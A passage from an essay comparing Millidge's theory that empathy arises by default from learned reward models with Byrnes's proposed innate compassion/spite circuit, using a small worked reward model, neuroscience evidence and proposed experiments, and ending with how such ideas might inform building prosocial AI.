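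If the argument is right, essentially all mammals should show some empathy, and so should birds, because they have a similar arrangement of reward circuits and general learning. Millidge's examples include rats that become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat shocked, elephants and dolphins that nurse the sick, and apes that comfort the loser of a fight. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that some territorial mammals show no general empathy. Millidge could answer that evolution removed it, since he holds that evolution often suppresses the default instead of building on it. But this makes the prediction hard to test, because any species without empathy could be explained the same way.

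Millidge has some evidence that suppression follows an initial empathic response. In a study that recorded the brain's magnetic fields, Israeli and Palestinian adolescents at first responded empathically to both groups. Their response to the other group then weakened, while their response to their own group grew. Millidge infers that people learn to exclude the other group, because evolution could not have encoded in advance who would be on which side. That seems right, but the initial response could still be innate.

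### Tofu, feta and a friend's lunch

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes calls the argument "really obviously flawed". He accepts that the brain's representations of self and other overlap, and that some value will spill over from self to other at first, but he denies that this spillover lasts.

His example is tofu and feta, which look alike and which people eat with a fork. A child who loves tofu may well expect to love feta the first time she sees it. But after one bite, her feelings about feta depend on how it tastes, not on her love of tofu, and this is still true when she is an adult.

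Eating tofu and watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it both involve somebody eating tofu, but only the eater should chew, and only the eater tastes anything or ends up full. A world model that could not separate these cases would make terrible predictions. Once it separates them, the reward model can learn a different value for each. Eating the tofu oneself brings the expected reward, but watching Ahmed eat it does not, and the resulting prediction error lowers the value the reward model assigns to the next meal he eats.

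Byrnes gave a numerical example of this in the discussion of *Towards empathy in RL agents and beyond*, a talk by the AI researcher Marc Carauleanu. An observer values the prospect of eating a cookie at 10 and, because of spillover, the prospect of Joe eating one at 2. When Joe eats his cookie, the observer gets no reward, so the 2 shrinks. After several cookies it is close to zero, and the observer no longer cares whether Joe gets one.

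A baby who likes hugs may therefore briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug, but Byrnes doubts that the effect lasts five minutes. His view fits one finding in rats, whose dopamine response to another rat's reward was significant only on the first trial.

Similarity can have lasting effects in other parts of life. In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a big spider and closes their eyes. People stay worried in this situation, even though genes can only make the sight of a spider unpleasant and cannot directly detect one that is out of view. If the resemblance between seen and unseen spiders affected only predictions, the person would expect something bad, feel no punishment, and gradually stop worrying. Byrnes concludes that the brain also generalizes *before* it issues the reward signal, so the thought of a hidden spider brings real punishment.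 By the same logic, concern for Ahmed will last only if his happiness triggers a real reward in the observer, and ordinary spillover doesn't supply one.

Spillover may also attach value to the wrong thing. A commenter on Millidge's essay points out that seeing another person's love of chocolate is more likely to make an observer want chocolate than want that person to have it. If chocolate is scarce, the result is conflict. Spillover would also make somebody who hates swimming sorry to see Alice swim, even if Alice loves it. Millidge's theory avoids this problem only if value spills over between similar feelings, such as enjoyment, rather than between similar activities. That is possible, but the observer would then have to work out what Alice feels before any value could spill over.

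### A model with three weights

A very small model makes it easier to see how quickly the correction works and what might prevent it. Describe a meal by three features: somebody eats, the eater is oneself, and the eater is someone else. One's own meal is (1, 1, 0) and brings a reward of 1. Another's meal is (1, 0, 1) and brings 0. The reward model has a weight for each feature, and its prediction is

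V = w(shared) + w(self) for one's own meal, and V = w(shared) + w(other) for another's.

After each meal, the weight of every feature that was present changes by αδ, where δ is the reward prediction error, r − V.

All three weights start at zero, and the learner experiences only its own meals. "Somebody eats" and "it is me" always occur together, so they share the credit equally, and the weights settle at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The learner correctly values its own meal at 1. It has never seen anyone else eat, but it already values another's meal at 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. This spillover requires no social machinery, just as Millidge says. It also grows with similarity. If the shared feature has a strength of 2 instead of 1, the spillover is 0.8, and if it has a strength of 0.5, the spillover is 0.2.

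The learner then starts watching others eat, and in each sweep it learns from one meal of its own and one of somebody else's, with α = 0.1. On the first sweep, its own meal produces no error, but the other's meal produces an error of −0.5. The shared weight falls to 0.45 and the weight for "other" to −0.05, so the spillover, which is their sum, falls to 0.40. It is about 0.09 after 10 sweeps and 0.03 after 20.

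The weights converge to (⅓, ⅔, −⅓), which gives one's own meal a value of 1 and anyone else's a value of 0. The shared feature keeps a positive weight, so the learner still uses one concept of eating for everyone. Overlapping representations are therefore not enough to produce lasting concern for others.

Three changes to the model preserve the spillover, and each matches a reply that someone has made to Byrnes or that he has considered himself.

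| Change to the model | Where the value of another's meal settles | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None; this is Byrnes's objection |
| Learning stops while the learner watches others | 0.5 | The brain protects spillover from correction |
| No feature indicates who is eating, and both cases are equally common | 0.5 | It costs too much to keep self and other apart |
| Another's meal brings the learner a reward of 0.4 | 0.4 | Children depend on the welfare of others |

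### Protecting the spillover

If the learner never updates while it watches someone else, nothing corrects the spillover. In a comment on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Byrnes similarly suggested that the brain detects when a thought simulates another person's feelings and can then withhold the error signal.

Millidge suggested that the brain passes the prediction error to another region, which works out whether the other individual is a friend or an enemy and then returns a reward or a punishment. The same signal could then produce shared happiness or schadenfreude. Byrnes asked how the region would tell friends from enemies, and how it would turn the signal into the whole range of social emotions. Their exchange did not resolve either question.

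Either mechanism would work, but neither follows automatically from a learned reward model. The brain has to recognize that an experience belongs to another person and then treat the resulting prediction errors differently from all others. Millidge allows that this rule might be learned or innate. If it is learned, the theory needs to explain what reward teaches the brain to keep making a prediction that fails every time. If it is innate, it is a dedicated mechanism, and empathy no longer arises by default.

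Byrnes gives a more detailed example of gated learning in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, from August 2025. He thinks innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch train a second, learned detector of people, which updates only when the innate ones indicate that a person is present. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people, so we can feel compassion for someone far away, and lack of contact doesn't weaken it. This gate would not rescue Millidge's argument, because it protects the brain's ability to recognize people rather than a value that has spilled over, and because it relies on detectors that evolution built.

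Carauleanu tried to explain empathy without a gate. Monkeys take risks for small amounts of juice but avoid risks when the amounts are large. If people are similar, the small reward they predict from a friend's cookie might feel like a gamble worth taking, and the small disappointment afterwards might not be enough to correct the prediction.

Byrnes replied that a taste for risk makes no difference when there is no real uncertainty, and gave another cookie example. Suppose you love plain chocolate chip cookies but don't care for the peanut butter kind, which look the same. If a sign identifies the cookies as peanut butter, and a trusted friend who has just eaten one agrees, you wouldn't take one on the off chance that both are wrong. It is even more certain that a cookie in your friend's mouth will not feed you. Carauleanu still thought risk might play some part, but agreed that the brain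 probably has special mechanisms to prevent the unlearning.

### The cost of keeping self and other apart

Without the two features that indicate who is eating, the learner can assign only one value to all meals, which is the average reward. If its own meals and others' meals are equally common, that value is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If others' meals were four times as common, it would value every meal, including its own, at 0.2. The learner values others' meals as much as its own because it cannot distinguish them, and an animal with this limitation would soon go hungry.

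Millidge makes the more modest claim that *complete* separation is wasteful. But complete separation is unnecessary, since two extra features were enough for the small model to assign value to its own meals and none to anyone else's.

That answer can fail once we add an injury, which is worth −1 to the learner when it is the victim and 0 when someone else is. The weight for "other" now has to cancel both a positive value for food and a negative value for injury, which a single number cannot do. If all four events are equally common and the features add up, the best compromise values food at 0.5 and injury at −0.5 whoever is affected. This spillover persists however long the learner trains, even though it can tell who is affected.

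To get rid of the spillover, the learner needs features for combinations, such as "*my* injury". If it needed one for every concept, this would require the duplication that Millidge thinks takes too many resources. But rewards reach the brain through relatively few channels. Features such as "I will taste this" and "this will hurt my body" cover thousands of foods and accidents, and a world model has to predict those things anyway. The brain also has cells that could mark an action as one's own, such as the parietal units that responded only to participants' own intended actions. The learner does need some extra features to separate self from other, but probably so few that little spillover would remain.

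A subtler version of this reply relies on regularization, which means techniques that stop a learner from fitting its data too closely, often by penalizing large weights. Byrnes mentioned it in his comment to Millidge and said he didn't know how it would work. It has some effect in the three-weight model. If the learner minimizes its squared errors plus the sum of its squared weights, another's meal keeps a value of 0.125 indefinitely. However, the learner's own meal is then worth only 0.625 instead of 1, which is a large error for a little concern. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes also doubts that ordinary regularization can stop an agent's desires from fitting its rewards too closely.

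The learner might also be able to separate the two cases, but only slowly. If the features for who is eating are only a tenth as strong as the shared one, the learner first drifts toward the average of the two rewards, then takes about 700 sweeps to halve the remaining spillover, compared with about seven in the original model. So "five minutes" may be much too short for young infants, if they distinguish only faintly between what happens to them and what happens to others. Such a faint distinction is less plausible in adults.

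### Habits of childhood

In the remaining variant, the baby correctly learns to value another's happiness because it predicts reward. A contented mother may feed her baby sooner, so her contentment predicts milk. If her contentment is worth 0.4 to the baby on average, the learned value settles at 0.4 and stays there while the benefit lasts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that this could be enough in a very social species whose young cannot look after themselves. The cartoon experiments that USC Dornsife described give the idea some support, because people who had learned to link a character's happiness with their own gains gave its preferences more weight, even when that meant giving something up.

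However, the benefit may end as children grow up. If it does, the same 20 sweeps that erased the original spillover cut 0.4 to about 0.02. Byrnes argues that real people are just as quick to drop childhood habits once their situation changes. He spent his childhood not driving, because it was illegal and dangerous for him, and started without hesitation when he was old enough. His bedtime, hobbies and religious practices changed too. Adolescents are notorious for not caring how their parents feel, even while they still depend on them. He also sees no reason why kindness to parents should extend to everyone, since children who call their parents "mom and dad" don't call strangers that.

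The driving example is not quite fair, because everyone knows that the ban ends at a certain age, and there is no such age for a child to stop loving her mother. People also keep a taste for the food and music they grew up with, but they still enjoy these things, and that pleasure keeps renewing the value. Supporting the childhood theory would require a case in which the value survives for decades without renewal.

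The commenter replied that kindness does get renewed. Adults are nice because they predict, correctly almost everywhere, that others will be nice in return. This surely explains a lot of ordinary courtesy. Byrnes answers that someone who is kind only for this reason will betray you when the incentives change, and that people recognize such behavior as flattery or insincerity. Kindness that persists when incentives change needs a different explanation. It could be a habit that people apply too widely, but adults don't usually overextend habits that far, just as they don't keep wearing winter coats in the tropics.

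Matthew Barnett, who joined the same discussion, thinks some of these habits turn into principles. In his view, most people learn that hurting others isn't in their own interest, come to see it as morally wrong, and so don't abandon the rule as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes points out that wearing shoes that fit and using a bookmark are also usually good ideas, but nobody thinks it's morally wrong not to do so.

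Barnett agreed that only some useful habits become moral ones. He suggested that these are the ones people learn in moral terms, perhaps because others trust you more if you refrain from stealing on principle. This is a sensible account of which rules become moral, but it doesn't explain why moral teaching influences people so strongly. Byrnes attributes that influence to another innate drive, to follow the norms of people one likes and admires.

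### Why a wince may outlast concern

If false predictions disappear so quickly, people should stop flinching at other people's injuries, yet Byrnes admits he still cringes a bit when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. He explains that tensing the stomach does almost no harm, while failing to tense it before a real blow could mean a serious injury. If a flash of movement has a 2% chance of coming before a blow, he would accept 50 false alarms for one successful defense. A well-designed learning rule should therefore make only a small change after each false alarm. He also rarely sees real punches, and the ones on television no longer affect him much.

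Deciding whether a plan is good or bad is more complicated than deciding whether to cringe, and Byrnes guesses that the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to it. The system that judges plans has to handle thoughts such as "I'll do X in order to avoid Y", where the whole plan looks better if Y is worse. A system that can do that should easily learn that a friend's meal is not one's own.

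This makes general learning a better explanation of contagion than of prosocial motivation. Another commenter made much the same distinction. A flinch at someone else's pain might survive both evolution and learning because it does little harm, but a rat that gives up food to avoid causing the flinch is worse off, and learning should correct that.

Millidge accepts that a good deal of correction happens, and says people generally lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. Byrnes suspects that much of this comes from learning to direct attention away from upsetting things. Millidge replies that people also get used to seeing others' happiness, which they should seek out if attention were the explanation. This is a good point, but it helps Byrnes more than Millidge, because the more spillover fades with experience, the less it can explain why adults still care about other people after watching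 them for decades.

### What both sides accept

When other commenters questioned him, Millidge agreed that strong optimization would probably eliminate the effect. He described spillover as a "natural hook" that evolution, or the designer of an artificial agent, could reinforce and extend. That claim is much weaker, and much easier to defend, than the claim that lasting concern arises by itself.

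Byrnes does not dispute the overlap. He thinks some of the same neurons that represent tofu are probably active whether he imagines eating it himself or imagines Ahmed eating it, and he expects the same of happiness. He also agrees that people simulate one another by default. In a comment on *Against empathy-by-default*, Jan Kulveit argued that the simplest way to predict another person is to run their situation through one's own brain, and that this will produce similar feelings. Byrnes replied that someone can work out how to pick up feta by remembering how they picked up tofu, without starting to like feta.

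The brain learns from prediction errors that Ahmed's happiness brings no food or relief from pain. But it keeps its concept of happiness, which it needs to understand both Ahmed and itself. That concept therefore remains available to any innate circuit that can detect it, and Byrnes thinks the brain has such a circuit.

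## The proposal of an innate circuit that reads learned feelings

If spillover fades, lasting concern for others needs another source. Byrnes proposes an innate drive that makes a friend's happiness rewarding and a friend's misery unpleasant. But he also thinks people learn nearly everything they know about friends, happiness and misery. So the drive has to respond to learned thoughts that take a different form in every brain.

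### Why genes cannot point to a friend's sadness

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum and makes up over 90% of human brain volume. He believes it starts out producing more or less random output and becomes useful through learning. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that genes specify, such as raising goosebumps in the cold. It also sends the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, an essay last revised in January 2026, Byrnes suggests that squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms but learn different things because their brainstems reward different things, such as burying nuts or gaining status.

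The Steering Subsystem has its own simple senses. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. Genes cannot connect this escape response to the visual cortex, because the cortical cells that will come to represent such shapes are not fixed in advance. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a second visual processor, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which detects a few simple patterns without learning them.

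You could learn that a friend is sad from a sob, a short text message or an empty chair at dinner, so no simple pattern corresponds to "my friend is sad". In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. The remark stings at once, even though understanding the insult takes learned concepts of Rita, politics and conversation, which the cortex stores as patterns of activity without labels. Byrnes calls the problem of connecting learned patterns to innate reactions *symbol grounding*, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

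Genes can't wire the right neurons to the drive, because the right neurons differ between people. Learning could make the connection only if the brain had a signal that indicated when the answer was right. A burn provides one for "this hurts me", but nothing so obvious happens in your body when a friend is sad.

### Reading a feeling as someone else's

Byrnes sets out his solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that revises a 2024 essay. The process he proposes has four steps.

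1. **Detecting another person.** Almost all animals behave differently toward their own species, as when they mate, fight or huddle, so Byrnes infers that they have innate detectors for it. In people, these would respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. They trigger a *social attention reflex*, a fast, involuntary shift of attention to the other person.

2. **Extending the reaction to thoughts.** People get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. Byrnes attributes this to *short-term predictors*, small learning circuits that take activity in the world model as input and learn to anticipate one particular innate reaction. After some experience with spiders, the word alone activates the predictor, whose output can then set off the reaction. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can trigger the social attention reflex.

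3. **Learning which concept is which feeling.** The cortex forms concepts from interoception, the sense of the body's own state. A special short-term predictor, the *interoceptive concept finder*, learns which of these concepts goes with, say, the innate signal for pleasure. It learns only while you are paying attention to your own body. If you are reading about a furious hero, your concept of rage is active while your body is only mildly annoyed, and learning from this mismatch would corrupt the link. The learning rate is therefore zero at such times, although the concept finder still produces output.

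4. **Looking away from oneself.** The social attention reflex briefly withdraws attention from your own body. Your concepts of feelings then no longer have to fit your own state, and they settle on whatever fits the person you are thinking about. If Zoe looks tense, your concept of stress becomes active and the concept finder responds to it. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes this signal to the Steering Subsystem, which treats it as Zoe's stress.

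Byrnes calls the result a *transient empathetic simulation*. It lasts a fraction of a second, and he thinks even this name may overstate it. You don't have to take Zoe's perspective or feel any stress, as long as the sight of her brings the concept of stress to mind. He also infers that social drives can respond directly only to what others feel, not to what they see or think. The hypothalamus has its own signals for pain and arousal, but it can't interpret a thought about Zoe looking at a saxophone.

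### Why the reading is not unlearned

Byrnes's objection to spillover was that the brain corrects predictions that keep failing. In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he explains why the objection doesn't apply to his own proposal.

A girl notices that she smiles when she is pleased, so she comes to associate smiling with pleasure. While she attends to her own feelings, the concept finder learns to link her concept of pleasure with the innate pleasure signal. Later she sees Ahmed smile. This activates her concept of smiling, then her concept of pleasure, and then the concept finder. Her own body is producing no pleasure, so an ordinary predictor would register an error and weaken the link. The concept finder keeps the link because its learning rate is zero while her attention is on Ahmed.

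Without this protection, the concept finder would also learn from other people's pleasure, with a target of 0. Suppose its only input is the concept of pleasure, its target is 1 when she is pleased herself, and she sees nine instances of other people's pleasure for each of her own. Its output would settle at (1 × 1 + 9 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.1, so it would barely respond to anyone's pleasure, including her own.

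The zero learning rate protects only her ability to recognize Ahmed's pleasure. Her reward model keeps learning while she watches him, so his happiness would still lose its value if it never brought her any reward. Byrnes's drive supplies that reward, so Ahmed's happiness would keep its value, as food does, because the predicted reward keeps coming.

### The compassion / spite circuit

The Steering Subsystem now has a signal that another person seems to feel good or bad. Byrnes proposes that a *compassion / spite circuit* turns it into reward or punishment for the observer. He draws the circuit as a diagram, which this formula simplifies:

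reward = gate × friend-or-enemy sign × arousal × the other's apparent pleasure.

The gate is 1 during the social attention reflex and 0 otherwise. The sign runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. Arousal, from 0 to 1, reflects how much the encounter seems to matter. Apparent pleasure is negative if the other person seems unhappy.

Suppose you find your friend Zoe crying. If the sign is 0.8, arousal is 0.5 and her apparent pleasure is −0.6, the reward is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.24, so the sight is unpleasant. If you cheer her up until her apparent pleasure is 0.5, the reward rises to +0.20, so comforting her makes you better off even if she never repays you.

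Suppose that a colleague who took credit for your work makes a fool of himself in front of the office. With a sign of −0.5, arousal of 0.8 and the same apparent pleasure of −0.6, the reward is 1 × (−0.5) × 0.8 × (−0.6) = +0.24, so you enjoy his embarrassment. The circuit thus explains how you can feel schadenfreude even when you read the other person's feelings correctly. This is harder to explain with theories in which one person's distress automatically produces distress in another.

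Byrnes included arousal because people react more strongly to some friends than to others. Someone may feel equally warm toward a neighbor and a boss but care much more whether the boss is pleased. The formula leaves out some things he suspects about arousal, such as that too much is unpleasant in itself. It also represents a bitter enemy only as a larger negative number, whereas Byrnes thinks an extreme value would trigger a physical attack.

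The friend-or-enemy sign depends partly on learning. Someone who gives you food when you are hungry becomes pleasant to think about, and Byrnes suggests that this moves the sign toward "friend". That would fit the findings that Swiss men's brains responded more to a Balkan man's pain after another Balkan man had helped them, and that rats freed strangers of whichever strain had raised them. Neither result is strong evidence for the circuit, since other theories explain both.

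The proposal is mainly a theory of prosocial motivation. The circuit makes a friend's grief unpleasant, but this does not explain how one person comes to share another's particular emotion. Byrnes has a separate explanation for that. He thinks that if the brain's prediction of a feeling is strong and lasts long enough, the Steering Subsystem acts on the prediction and puts the observer in a similar state.

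He also thinks the circuit makes people want to be liked. The social attention reflex fires especially often when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. The circuit therefore often rewards you when that person is pleased with you.

### Generalization before and after the reward

People care about friends even when those friends are absent. *Social drives 1* gives the example of a spider that stays frightening after you close your eyes, which suggests how a built-in reward could extend to friends you can't see.

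Suppose the reward model predicts −6 for the unseen spider. If the brain generalizes only after the reward signal, no punishment arrives, so the prediction shrinks toward zero, just as spillover does.

If the brain also generalizes *before* the reward signal, a short-term predictor responds to the thought of the spider and causes the Steering Subsystem to issue a real punishment of, say, −6. The reward model's prediction is then correct, so it lasts. The short-term predictor also has little to correct, because its output caused the reaction it predicted. Byrnes calls this "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy".

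Thoughts about people can work in the same way. If someone important makes a confusing remark and you realize an hour later that it was a compliment, the thought alone makes you feel good immediately. News that a distant friend is ill can also hurt, even though you can't see or hear them.

Much of the disagreement between Millidge and Byrnes is about this distinction. Millidge's spillover happens after the reward signal, while Byrnes's drive turns an earlier generalization into reward.

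### What is established and what is conjecture

There is strong evidence that the hypothalamus controls some social behavior, including the mouse experiments on fighting and grooming. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*, a 2021 review, reports that activating cells in one small part of it made mice attack even inanimate objects. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic assessment of Byrnes's work, notes that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if genes specified those areas in detail, but it doesn't show what the cells do.

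The evidence for innate face detectors is fairly good. According to the review *Fast Detector/First Responder*, newborns turn toward face-like patterns immediately after birth, when their cortex is still immature. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, proposed that the superior colliculus detects faces. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, found that cells there favor faces within 50 milliseconds, sooner than the face areas of the cortex do. But when they inactivated the main relay from the eye to the cortex, the response almost disappeared. The fast detector apparently depends on early visual cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem, though he says he isn't certain that the superior colliculus is the right place for the detector.

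No experiment has shown that the hypothalamus reads another individual's feelings from the cortex. The closest is in a 2023 paper by Noritake, Ninomiya and colleagues, *Chemogenetic dissection of a prefrontal-hypothalamic circuit for socially subjective reward valuation*. Two macaques took turns as the subject, each facing a partner, while pictures showed each animal's chance of getting water. When the subject's own chance stayed at 20%, it licked less in anticipation as the partner's chance rose from 25% to 75%. The team then used a drug to silence only the cells that connect the medial prefrontal cortex to the lateral hypothalamus. After that, the partner's chance no longer affected one monkey's licking and affected the other's less, but both monkeys responded to their own chances as before.

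A pathway from the cortex to the hypothalamus carries information about what another animal will get, and an animal doesn't need it to judge its own rewards. That is encouraging for Byrnes, but the effect was small and looks like envy, not compassion. The two monkeys never received water on the same trial, so water for the partner meant none for the subject. The subject could have responded to missing out without representing how its partner felt.

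Asterisk cites songbirds as evidence that the brain can compute rewards from something it has learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely its own notes match that song. When the bird sings to a mate, these error signals weaken and it stops adjusting its song. The learned template and the pause in learning both resemble parts of Byrnes's proposal, though neither involves another bird's feelings.

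Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of his proposal. He calls the division of the brain, the innate detectors, and the short-term predictors "rock-solid in my mind", feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning, and describes the compassion / spite circuit as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

| Part of the proposal | Innate or learned | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
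| Detectors of one's own species | Innate | Good, though the fast response to faces depends on the cortex |
| Concepts such as "Zoe" and "stressed" | Learned | Good, though how much structure the cortex starts with is disputed |
| Interoceptive concept finder | Learned, under an innate rule about when to learn | Conjecture |
| Social attention reflex and gate | Innate | Conjecture |
| Friend-or-enemy sign | An innate signal that experience attaches to particular individuals | Cells for attack and grooming exist; a single sign is conjecture |
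| Reward for a friend's pleasure | Innate | Conjecture |

The proposal is therefore a hybrid in which bodily reactions such as arousal are innate, but people learn the concepts of feelings and the outward signs that go with them. Heyes could accept the learned part, since a girl who links smiling with pleasure by noticing her own smiles is learning much as Learned Matching describes. But according to Byrnes, she would find a friend's pleasure rewarding because of a dedicated mechanism, not because she had learned to.

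Byrnes is still revising the proposal. The 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* had a "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a signal that one is thinking of another member of one's species. Byrnes replaced it with the social attention reflex in April 2026. In May he rewrote the sections on attention and learning to remove "errors and muddled thinking", and introduced the interoceptive concept finder. He has only loose guesses about where these mechanisms are in the brain. He would look for the reflex in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, but now leans slightly toward the lateral side because the proposal changed from a lasting state to a fast reflex. He writes "I really don't know" about the concept finder's location, but guesses the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, or possibly the insula.

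### Objections and rival accounts

Byrnes gives four reasons to believe in transient empathetic simulations. The idea seems right introspectively, because pride in impressing a friend is strongest when one imagines the friend being impressed. The signals would arise automatically if his model of the brain is correct. He can think of no other way to build most social instincts. He also thinks he has found a specific example, the drive to feel liked.

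The appeal to introspection is weak because his theory depends on brief shifts of attention, which he warns people are bad at noticing. The argument from elimination requires ruling out every serious alternative, and at least one remains.

Evolution could have built detectors for the outward signs of emotion, such as sobs and frightened faces, and connected them directly to reward and punishment. The brain would then not need to withdraw attention from its own body. Recent evidence makes such detectors more credible. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, identified two largely separate groups of cells, one that quickly responds more strongly to threatening expressions and another that responds more strongly to fearful ones after a delay. The hypothalamic cells also respond to the sight of a fight, apparently even in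 inexperienced mice, which suggests that innate circuits can detect some social events directly.

Byrnes replies that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also doubts that fleeting facial expressions could trigger strong innate reactions for years without people becoming good at noticing them. These are reasonable arguments against relying on faces alone, but they don't rule out innate reactions to sounds such as sobbing, which blind people can hear. Byrnes allows that rats may help each other simply because a happy squeak is rewarding.

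A detector for sobs could also explain why a letter about a friend's illness hurts, because short-term predictors could extend the reaction from sobs to letters, just as they extend fear from the sight of a spider to the word. This rival theory less easily explains responses to feelings that have no clear outward sign, such as quiet regret. If people who know about such feelings respond to them as strongly as to open distress, that favors Byrnes's proposal.

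Others have proposed related ideas without an innate drive. Ondobaka, Kilner and Friston (2017) argue in *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* that people understand other minds partly by using predictions about their own bodily states. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* discusses the idea that an infant who cannot tune out signals from the body may have trouble separating self from other. Both ideas overlap with Byrnes's account of how the brain reads a feeling. But they concern mentalizing and the sense of self, and accurately recognizing someone's misery does not by itself give a person a reason to relieve it.

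Readers of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* raised other problems. One doubted that "she's happy" has enough in common with actually being happy for the concept finder to respond to both. If it did, the reader argued, people could make themselves feel good just by telling themselves that their friends were happy. Byrnes answered that people can't believe whatever they like, just as someone at a desk in Boston generally can't believe they are scuba diving off Madagascar. He agreed that people sometimes deceive themselves about how their friends are doing. But he withheld part of his answer because it involves details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to discuss publicly, so nobody else can check that part.

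Another critic argued that the learning isn't selective enough. If a spider drops onto an old exercise bike, the predictor should also learn to associate exercise bikes with fear. Byrnes accepted this but said that the effect would usually be too weak to notice and would fade after a few harmless encounters with bikes. That reply works for spiders, because they are rare, but a concept finder that often picked up the wrong concepts would be a bigger problem, because it would misread everyone.

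### Recordings that could refute it

The withdrawal of attention from one's own body is probably the easiest step to test. Parts of the insula track bodily signals such as the heartbeat. When a person or animal notices another, some areas that represent bodily feelings should stop tracking the observer's own body for a fraction of a second. If none of them stops, the gate would pass on the observer's own feelings, and the proposal would fail.

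Byrnes suggests looking for the social attention reflex by starting from an innate face detector, tracing its outputs and testing each target in turn. Some group of cells should both respond to the sight, sound and smell of the animal's own species and redirect attention. If thorough recordings in the hypothalamus and brainstem found no such group, the proposed circuit would have no trigger.

Some cells in the rat cingulate respond both to the rat's own pain and to another rat's. They are natural candidates for a concept finder, since the cingulate is one of the places where Byrnes expects one. He predicts that such cells will keep responding to another rat's pain however many times the observer sees it and remains unharmed. If the response fades as quickly as any other failed prediction, his objection to Millidge applies to his own theory too. Dopamine would be a poor measure for this test.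 Rats' dopamine response to another rat's reward faded after one trial, but a response to prediction error would also fade if the observer enjoyed the sight and had come to expect it.

In a further test, researchers could show the same rat a companion in pain and then a rival in pain. The concept finder should respond similarly to both, while the reward signal from the hypothalamus should change from negative to positive. If researchers could turn a rival into a companion without changing that signal, the proposal would be wrong about the friend-or-enemy sign. Silencing the connection between the two regions should make the rat stop working to help its companion without changing its reaction to its own pain.

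These experiments require knowing which of many small groups of cells to record. Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". Byrnes thinks a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain could be available within years. The diagram could show whether the necessary connections exist, but researchers would still have to record from living animals to find out whether learning stops when one animal turns its attention to another.

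## Building prosocial AI by generalization and experience

Testing Byrnes's circuit in animals could take years, but if people learn to care about each other without such a circuit, AI designers may not need one either. Different theories of how empathy is learned would require different engineering, though. A designer who accepted Millidge's theory of spillover would work on how closely an AI's representations of people resemble its representations of itself, and on how well its reward model can tell the two apart. A designer who accepted Heyes's theory of learned associations would work on what the AI experiences and who is with it at the time.

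Both approaches face the same doubts. Further training may teach the AI to distinguish between itself and people. It has no body or hunger, so it may have little experience of its own to generalize from. It may assume that people want what it wants. An AI could also match people's feelings perfectly without caring about those people.

### Bringing people within range

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge suggests choosing the reward model's architecture or training data so that it generalizes toward human experiences. Designers might also edit the AI's internal representations, moving those of people it ought to care about closer to those of things it already values. During training, they could use test situations to measure which people the reward model responds to and how strongly it responds to what happens to them.

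The tests are probably the most useful of these ideas, because they would work regardless of where the AI's concern came from. But some of the test injuries should not interfere with the AI's task. Otherwise, a delivery robot's reward model might assign a low reward to an injured pedestrian only because accidents block the road.

Millidge sees reasons both to hope and to doubt that the representations will be similar. An AI that learns from human writing and pursues human goals should come to understand human experience well. But it may have no body, run across a data center, and have a mind that anyone can copy. In *niceness is unnatural*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares finds it plausible that people model each other with the machinery they use to model themselves. He thinks this shortcut works well between humans but would serve an AI less well, because imagining itself in a person's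 situation would often lead it to misjudge the person.

An AI that has never needed food, for example, has no bad experience of hunger to carry over to a hungry person. It has even less to draw on than people who cannot feel pain, since they have at least been frightened and sad. It may have read a great deal about hunger, but none of that reading was painful. A designer could punish the AI for having a low battery, but that has little in common with being hungry.

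There is some evidence that language models connect their own minds with other minds despite having no body. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Keeling, 2026) reports that safety training which discourages models from attributing consciousness to themselves also makes them attribute less of a mind to animals and natural objects. Strengthening a "consciousness" direction in the models' internal activity reversed both effects, and their ability to reason about other minds stayed intact. This is encouraging for Millidge's idea of editing representations, since changing how the models represented themselves also changed how they represented others. But the change was in their beliefs about who has a mind, and a model can believe that a dog has a mind without valuing the dog's welfare.

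### Trading places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, made an agent value another's situation by imagining itself there. Their starting point was deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns how much future reward to expect from each action. In their version, Empathic DQN, the program also constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and another individual have swapped places, and uses the agent's own network to estimate how good that state would be. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns a weighted average. Leaving out the discount on future rewards, it is

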